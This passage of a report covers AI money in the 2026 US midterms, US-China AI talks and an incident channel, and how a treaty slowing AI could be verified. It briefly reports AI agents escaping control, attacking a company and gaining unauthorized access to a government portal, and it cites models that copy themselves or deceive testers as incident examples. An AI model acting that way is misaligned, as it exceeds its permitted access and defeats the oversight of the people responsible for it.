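| **Spending on Bores** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The funding figures come from Koltai and the spending figures from Stan. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that at least some of Anthropic's money came on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

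Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but this was less of a victory for Leading the Future than it looked. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Bores had also been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

CNBC reported that by the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. That record is a poor measure of its influence on the general election, in which it spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called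 her "Data Center Darline", won.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that night and that anger over data centers helped shape key races. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Few of the ads made the China argument, so the results do not show that voters rejected it. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by Stan's figure, but the money did not buy the industry much protection from voters who were worried about other things.

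### The same argument for opposite policies

At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz attacked a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited which chips and model weights each could buy. He said it would have "handed over key markets to China". In March, Lehane had argued for keeping the three tiers, with changes, to protect the American lead over China. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to beat China, and thought doing so required more federal research money and a bill on technical standards.

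Companies also disagree about what competition with China requires, and each tends to favor something that would help its own business.

| Company | What it wants because of China | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No state rules on frontier models, free use of copyrighted work | Lower costs |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | Weaker Chinese competitors |
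| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | More sales |
| Meta | Freedom to release open-weight models | A wider audience for its models |
| Scale AI | A national reserve of AI data | Demand for data services |

The last row comes from April 2025 testimony by Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. He also asked Congress to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Throw Billions at Startup That Leads AI Data Market* (2025).

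Meta has used the China argument to defend open weights for longer than any other company. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Meta, 2024) warned that China was racing to develop its own open models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that China would set the global standard if America did not. Fortune (2024) called the timing awkward because Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model. According to Platformer, most of Meta's submission on the Action Plan also defended open models.

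In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside a set of small open models that can run on a laptop. According to Nolan (2026), he argued that American open models were critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. The second point was also a criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

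### Facebook's earlier use of it

Zuckerberg had used China as an argument against regulation before the debate turned to AI. When he testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which suggested answering any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The Federal Trade Commission still sued in December 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

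In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Facebook's parent company had paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn the public against the Chinese-owned app TikTok. According to emails the paper obtained, the firm wanted to present TikTok as the real threat while Facebook was taking the criticism. Targeted Victory's founder, Zac Moffatt, who now co-leads Leading the Future, said the article mischaracterized the firm's work.

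Facebook stood to gain if people feared TikTok. But in 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, partly because they thought Beijing could access Americans' data. Whether they were right about that does not depend on Facebook's motives.

### The chief executives split

In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Altman and Amodei, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and that governments should write shared rules for it, Roytburg reported. Zuckerberg told NBC News the same week that he disagreed about what the industry needed.

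Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the council a different warning, that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open model from China.

Roytburg noted that large, well-funded companies would find it easiest to meet the testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei proposed. Arguing for shared rules can therefore serve these companies' interests too. While Altman was asking for rules, OpenAI's president was still one of the largest donors to a group that campaigns against them.

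### Sincere or convenient

When a company benefits from a claim, the claim needs checking, but it may still be true. Lehane wrote in 2025 that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing, and later measurements mostly support him. Clegg's warning also held up fairly well. A year after he gave it, Chinese models were handling a large share of the world's AI workloads, though this doesn't show that Meta's models were the right response.

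Outsiders can't check everything a lab knows, so it is still useful to know whether a speaker believes the argument. The best sign is support for measures that would cost the speaker money. Chip controls are a poor test for OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy chips and compete with the Chinese labs that the controls restrict. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the CCP. That is better evidence, although cutting them off may also have helped Anthropic by making Claude harder to copy. Nvidia could provide similar evidence by supporting a control that reduced its own sales.

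Someone who sincerely makes the China argument should also accept it when it counts against their own position. If Meta is worried about China's armed forces, it has to explain why releasing models they can use for free is worth the risk. It may have a good answer, since Chinese labs now release stronger open models than American labs do.

Changes of position are harder to interpret. Altman favored licensing in 2023, opposed government approval in 2025 and asked for shared rules in 2026. The blogger who quoted his 2025 testimony guessed that he was fitting in with the mood in Washington. By 2026 his own company's agents had broken out, which gave him a new reason to want rules.

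Security may be the clearest test of a company's motives, because stolen weights threaten the American lead more than state safety laws do. Lehane suggested security requirements for data centers in allied countries, but the federal framework he proposed for American labs was "purely voluntary". A company that was mainly afraid of China could ask Congress to require strong protection of model weights, and accept the cost and delay for its own models.

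## Official talks between the United States and China

American politicians and companies have often cited competition with China as a reason to reject limits on AI. But the two governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024, with long gaps between talks. By early December 2026 they had endorsed one principle about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither had promised to limit what its AI labs build.

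### The Geneva meeting

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one, which also included officials from the agencies in charge of science, industry and the internet.

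The two sides published separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and both called the discussion constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Officials later discussed a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

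### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account of the meeting included the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

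The commitment covers only the final decision, not the systems a leader relies on to know what is happening. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Humans would still have been in control if a less skeptical officer had passed the warning on. An AI that interprets satellite data could mislead a president in the same way without making a decision itself. The Lima statement also leaves out AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.

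Even this narrow statement was hard to get. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China has long resisted negotiating about nuclear weapons while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American one. It had about 600 warheads at the time, compared with about 3,700 in the US military stockpile, and secrecy helps to protect a smaller force. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. That September, about 60 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed principles that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to join them. Beijing may have accepted the Lima wording two months later because it did not limit the number of weapons or require inspections.

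Neither country can check that the other is keeping its promise of human control over nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program would give the order to fire. To prove that a human was in control, a state would have to open its nuclear command system to its rival, which might then learn how to disable it. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as human control, which could range from a long discussion among advisers to an exhausted officer having four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

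A promise that nobody can check still has some value if neither side much wants to break it, and few leaders would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main exception is a state that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter for that reason, but kept officers in the chain of command. Governments and labs, by contrast, have strong reasons to keep building frontier AI, so the Lima statement is a weak precedent for a slowdown.

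### From a trade war back to AI

The AI talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments held no formal ones that year. They fought a trade war for much of the year, and when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, they mostly settled trade disputes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market. China's account of the meeting listed AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation.

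AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The leaders also adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese officials have since used to describe the AI talks.

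CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on strategic stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Beijing may have been sincere about AI risks, but it had reasons to want calm talks with Washington whatever it thought of those risks.

The next talks took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. There, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive.

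Security officials and diplomats led the talks in Geneva, but the officials who negotiate tariffs led the ones in New York. This gave AI a place in regular meetings that both presidents care about, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. China has cut off other talks with Washington over unrelated disputes, including several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

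### Two accounts of the Washington summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published a list of outcomes. AI was the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same.

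| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

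The White House said Xi had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text and Xinhua's report on the leaders' next meeting both call the technology AI throughout. The difference matters little in practice, but it shows that one government's account may include a claim that the other's omits.

Neither the American nor the Chinese text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American text lacks a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other.

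According to the Chinese text, the two countries' armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter if a military AI system caused a confrontation, though AI was not its subject. Wu reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

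*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, soon gave some idea of why the text was so thin. It cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to deal with specific issues in November. The account suggested that the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report.

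### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements.

AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima, because a commander who approves an operation in the morning and leaves the software to run it all day has been involved.

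China's official account does not confirm the understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Xi may have agreed privately to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

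Either way, Bessent's wording might not change much, because both countries could probably accept it without giving up any weapons. The Pentagon's policy already requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would apply to almost no weapon an army would want.

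The understanding would go further than the Lima statement if China confirmed it, because most military AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It would also be harder to keep, because a ship's defenses may have only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones, while a leader has time to think about most uses of nuclear weapons unless an attack is already incoming.

### What Trump and Xi will accept

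On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He had taken much the same position in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi talks more about danger. In Washington he said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China still wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with the dialogue with the United States running alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

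In these public statements, Xi sounds closer to the slow-down position than Trump. But he has not publicly offered to limit how capable Chinese models become, and he would lose nothing by asking Trump to accept rules that Trump has already refused. If the United States proposed a real limit, China's response would show whether it had been sincere.

For now, Trump and Xi agree on little beyond communication between their governments, which leaves both countries free to continue developing AI. Trump can accept this because it creates no global authority, and Xi can accept it because it treats China as an equal. That probably explains the form of the agreements so far.

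### The November session and the Miami summit

According to the Chinese text, the new dialogue was to hold a session in November. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred him to the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

In his November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share testing methods and best practices for keeping human judgment in charge. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,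 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. On November 24 the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may have postponed the session or counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. If officials did meet, they have not published any of the definitions the Chinese side had left for November.

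Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and decide what happens to their trade truce. The G20 seems unlikely to agree on AI rules because, as Stan reported, the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Trump and Xi could still make a separate announcement, such as who will answer the incident channel. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include AI.

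### When would anyone use the channel?

The strongest argument for the incident channel is that a country could mistake an AI accident for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials might well have concluded that American spies were responsible. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to shut the agent out could then have prevented retaliation.

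But the message could work only if Beijing believed it. A state that had deliberately carried out a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway model. The first few alerts would therefore need to include evidence the other side could check, such as records of what the agent did.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it, so a hotline between capitals won't help much if a lab waits two weeks to tell its own government. California's SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and only to the state government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model that misbehaves during a private test may not count as one.

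Each side would also have reasons to stay silent. A warning that a model has escaped reveals to the rival what the model can do and which security measures failed. It could also embarrass the company and give politicians at home a reason to regulate it. Without an agreed threshold, officials could easily persuade themselves that an awkward case was not serious enough to report.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with some of these problems in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. These events were fairly easy to recognize. An AI agreement could start with similarly clear cases, such as a model that gains access to a computer system in the other country or copies itself outside its developer's control. Harder cases, such as a model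 that deceives its testers, could come later.

### Does talking prevent crises?

Supporters of regular talks argue that officials who already know each other handle emergencies better. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Such contacts might continue even if Trump and Xi become less friendly.

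Some historical evidence supports direct communication between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following June. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, they used it to explain what they were doing, including why American warships were moving in the Mediterranean.

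China's record with such lines is worse. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and China refused. Chinese officials often withhold talks from a government that has offended them, while American officials think talking matters most when relations are bad. An AI channel would be much more reliable if technical staff on both sides tested it every week and could use it without asking their leaders.

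Even a working hotline does little to slow a race. After the United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963, they became better at avoiding accidental war but also built far more weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads that year to about 40,000 in 1986.

Critics can call the AI talks an easy substitute for restraint, because leaders get credit for acting responsibly and the public worries less while the labs carry on as before. Trump can cite the talks when he rejects global rules, and Xi can use them to speak about human control without restricting DeepSeek or Alibaba.

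This criticism is right that the two governments have given up little. None of their agreements limits the size of a training run, requires a safety test or lets one country check what the other is doing. But the talks may not have replaced anything better. Trump had rejected a slowdown before he agreed to the dialogue, and China had not offered one. Without the talks, the two countries would probably be racing just as fast, with fewer ways to explain an accident to each other.

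The more serious risk is that the talks never get beyond exchanging views. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step toward that, and it might suit both sides because each could adopt a good test without trusting the other. But comparing tests would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed one. The talks would start to restrain the race only if both governments agreed to hold back such models.

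## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and checked

The agreements between the United States and China don't limit what their AI labs build, but several people have worked out what a limit might look like. Since neither government trusts the other, most of the difficulty is in checking that both comply.

### What the proposals would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. This is a low ceiling, since DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1.

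Scher and colleagues also propose outlawing research that leads toward superintelligence. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades. Countries that kept working on superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt the work.

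The AI Futures Project's Plan A, set out in *AI 2040*, is less strict. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes it as a deal between the two countries in 2029, a pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and a restart in 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to how governments already regulate eggs or milk.

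In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill to ban some kinds of AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison. The ban would cover what most people call AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but Trump could still veto it.

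Amodei proposed more gradual steps to the UN Security Council that same day, starting with narrow bans, then verification, and then a global alert system. One ban would cover AI bioweapons, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. Countries would give up very little by agreeing to it, because biological weapons are already illegal. That makes the ban a plausible first step, but it would not slow frontier AI.

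### Stopping alone or together

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries, but the United States would pause without waiting for them, and so would start out pausing alone. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Gan, an economist, estimates that closing a six-month lead would take 12 months, because a follower that learns mostly by copying slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

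His model also gives a rough estimate of what a joint pause would add. He assumes a very dangerous world, in which the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces this to 29%, and a 12-month joint pause reduces it only slightly more, to 27%. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than that without losing first place. The two countries can pause together for longer, and a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

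These figures assume that the danger ends once one country safely finishes building its most advanced AI. If the other country then builds its own with weaker safety research, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. A joint pause therefore achieves little in this model unless both countries use the results of the safety research.

Trump's complaint that slowing down would help China applies to the bill much more than to MIRI's treaty, which would stop Chinese labs too. Even a deal between the US and China would eventually need other countries to join, since Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years.

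### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for checking a slowdown focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that training requires huge amounts of computing hardware, which takes up space and is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that inspectors would have to track new chips, monitor the chips in known data centers, and find hidden ones.

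Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten also count only three producers of high-bandwidth memory. That leaves out China's own suppliers, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

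At a known data center, joint teams could guard the gates to make sure nobody moved chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, and the United States and the Soviet Union planned similar monitoring for their missile treaties. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches, or measure the chips' power use and network traffic. If they still had doubts, they could switch the chips off.

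People who work on a secret project might also report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These incentives would probably work better in the United States, where staff already criticize their labs in public, than in China.

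| Method | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centers | In use, but unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Sales and ownership records | Who has the chips | In use, with large gaps |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Available, but only with the utility's help |
| Guards, cameras and inspectors | Chips entering or leaving a known site | Existing technology that needs an agreement |
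| Rerunning declared training | False claims about a training run | Proposed, but not ready |
| Chips that report their own use | Forbidden training | Early research |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects | In use in finance |

Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country can't refuse. No country has ever used this right, so a similar clause in an AI treaty might not do much by itself.

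### A hidden data center

Suppose China plans to sign MIRI's treaty but starts diverting the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to a secret site a year beforehand. The chips would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price and, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would draw about 130 megawatts. China would have just as much reason to worry about a secret American site.

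China could probably get that many chips. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work. The AI Futures Project estimates that in a year China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. That share of today's stock would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

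The site would exceed the treaty's training limit within a day. The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach it, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| H100s | Power | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large industrial site | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days |
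| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter shipping container | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to hide, though they don't rule it out. Satellites could spot the construction and the cooling equipment, and the electricity company would notice the demand unless the site made its own power. They cite a program that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

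China could therefore split the chips among 100 small sites and link them over the internet. Each site would be harder to spot, but the operation would involve more deliveries to explain and more people who might talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would very probably be caught. Hiding the chips on the seabed would be harder still, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and other countries can track the ships that lay power cables.

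Finding a hidden site helps only if it happens before the cheating country catches up. In Gan's model, a country six months behind that secretly continues its whole AI program catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. A hidden site with a sixteenth of that country's computing power would take about 21 months by his simplified formula, because under his assumptions its own research would go about a quarter as fast. If inspectors and spies took nine months on average to find such sites, they would find about 90% of them in time.

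Nobody knows whether nine months is realistic, because the intelligence agencies that would do much of the searching keep their abilities secret. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for far longer.

The time available to detect cheating also shrinks during a pause if countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up, compared with 12 months if it cheats from the start. With his illustrative figures, monitoring is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months, or 32 months if it costs half as much. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than either. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips would presumably hold for longer.

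Even imperfect detection can deter cheating. With Gan's figures, a 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough, because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement and returns to a race. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that thinks losing would be permanent is unlikely to accept that risk.

### What could defeat the checks

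Secretly breaking an agreement would take fewer chips each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, few enough that satellites might miss the site.

This is why they also want to restrict research, which is much harder to check. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this research. He guesses that making it a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous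 level. That seems plausible for human researchers, but AI systems will probably do more of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how it should work. Plan A would hold back new algorithms while letting the number of chips grow, and would make research open so that everyone could see the dangers. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all. Another asked what would happen if both governments then learned of an algorithm so efficient that either could run a superintelligence in secret. Inspections would then be of little use, and the deal would last only if each government feared what its own AI would do.

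No treaty can recall open-weight models that have already been released. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, ban further training of them above 10^23 operations. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about six months, so people could still improve the models somewhat. A slowdown would therefore do little about hackers who already have Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could prevent the release of a much more dangerous model, which is its supporters' main aim.

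Inspections could also give away secrets, because an inspector with access to a rival's chips might learn how its best models work or what its armed forces do with them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this tradeoff between transparency and security among the main challenges. In principle, software could check a lab's code and report only violations, and cryptography could confirm a training run without revealing its details. But researchers have not finished developing most of the methods that would protect secrets best. For now, the main options at sensitive sites are to let inspectors in or switch the chips off.

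### The 1963 test ban

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater is a useful precedent because verification determined what it covered. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell apart from earthquakes without inspecting the site. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. War on the Rocks, a website about national security, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The final treaty left out underground tests.

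The treaty worked for the tests it covered. Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since, and neither had to let inspectors in. Governments could similarly start by limiting the largest data centers, which Epoch AI's *Data centers* already tracks using satellite images and permits.

Satellites can't show what a data center is doing. A forbidden training run may look just like the same chips answering customers' questions, whereas a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is unmistakable. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also left the United States and the Soviet Union free to improve their weapons through underground tests, and they did. That treaty still reduced radioactive fallout, but an AI treaty that left out small-scale research might achieve much less, because that research could eventually make the large data centers unnecessary.

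France and China refused to sign and carried on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty could still work without them, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, one country that refused to stop could cause a disaster.

### Preparing before anyone agrees

The most immediate objection is that neither Trump nor Xi has offered to limit frontier AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks AI arms control may be imperative but will be hard to achieve. The lack of political will is a good reason to doubt that a slowdown will happen soon, but it doesn't show that one would fail if leaders changed their minds, perhaps after a serious accident.

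Governments could prepare for an agreement without slowing down. MIRI suggests starting with openness and confidence-building measures, and IFP, which also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Neither country would have to give up computing power to test a monitored gate or agree on how to count chips.

Waiting would make a slowdown harder to check, because every year adds chips that somebody may later have to find. Joint monitoring of data center gates, one of the simpler checks, could take up to two years to set up. If governments began only after a disaster, they would have to rely on each other's word during that time, when they had the least reason to trust it.
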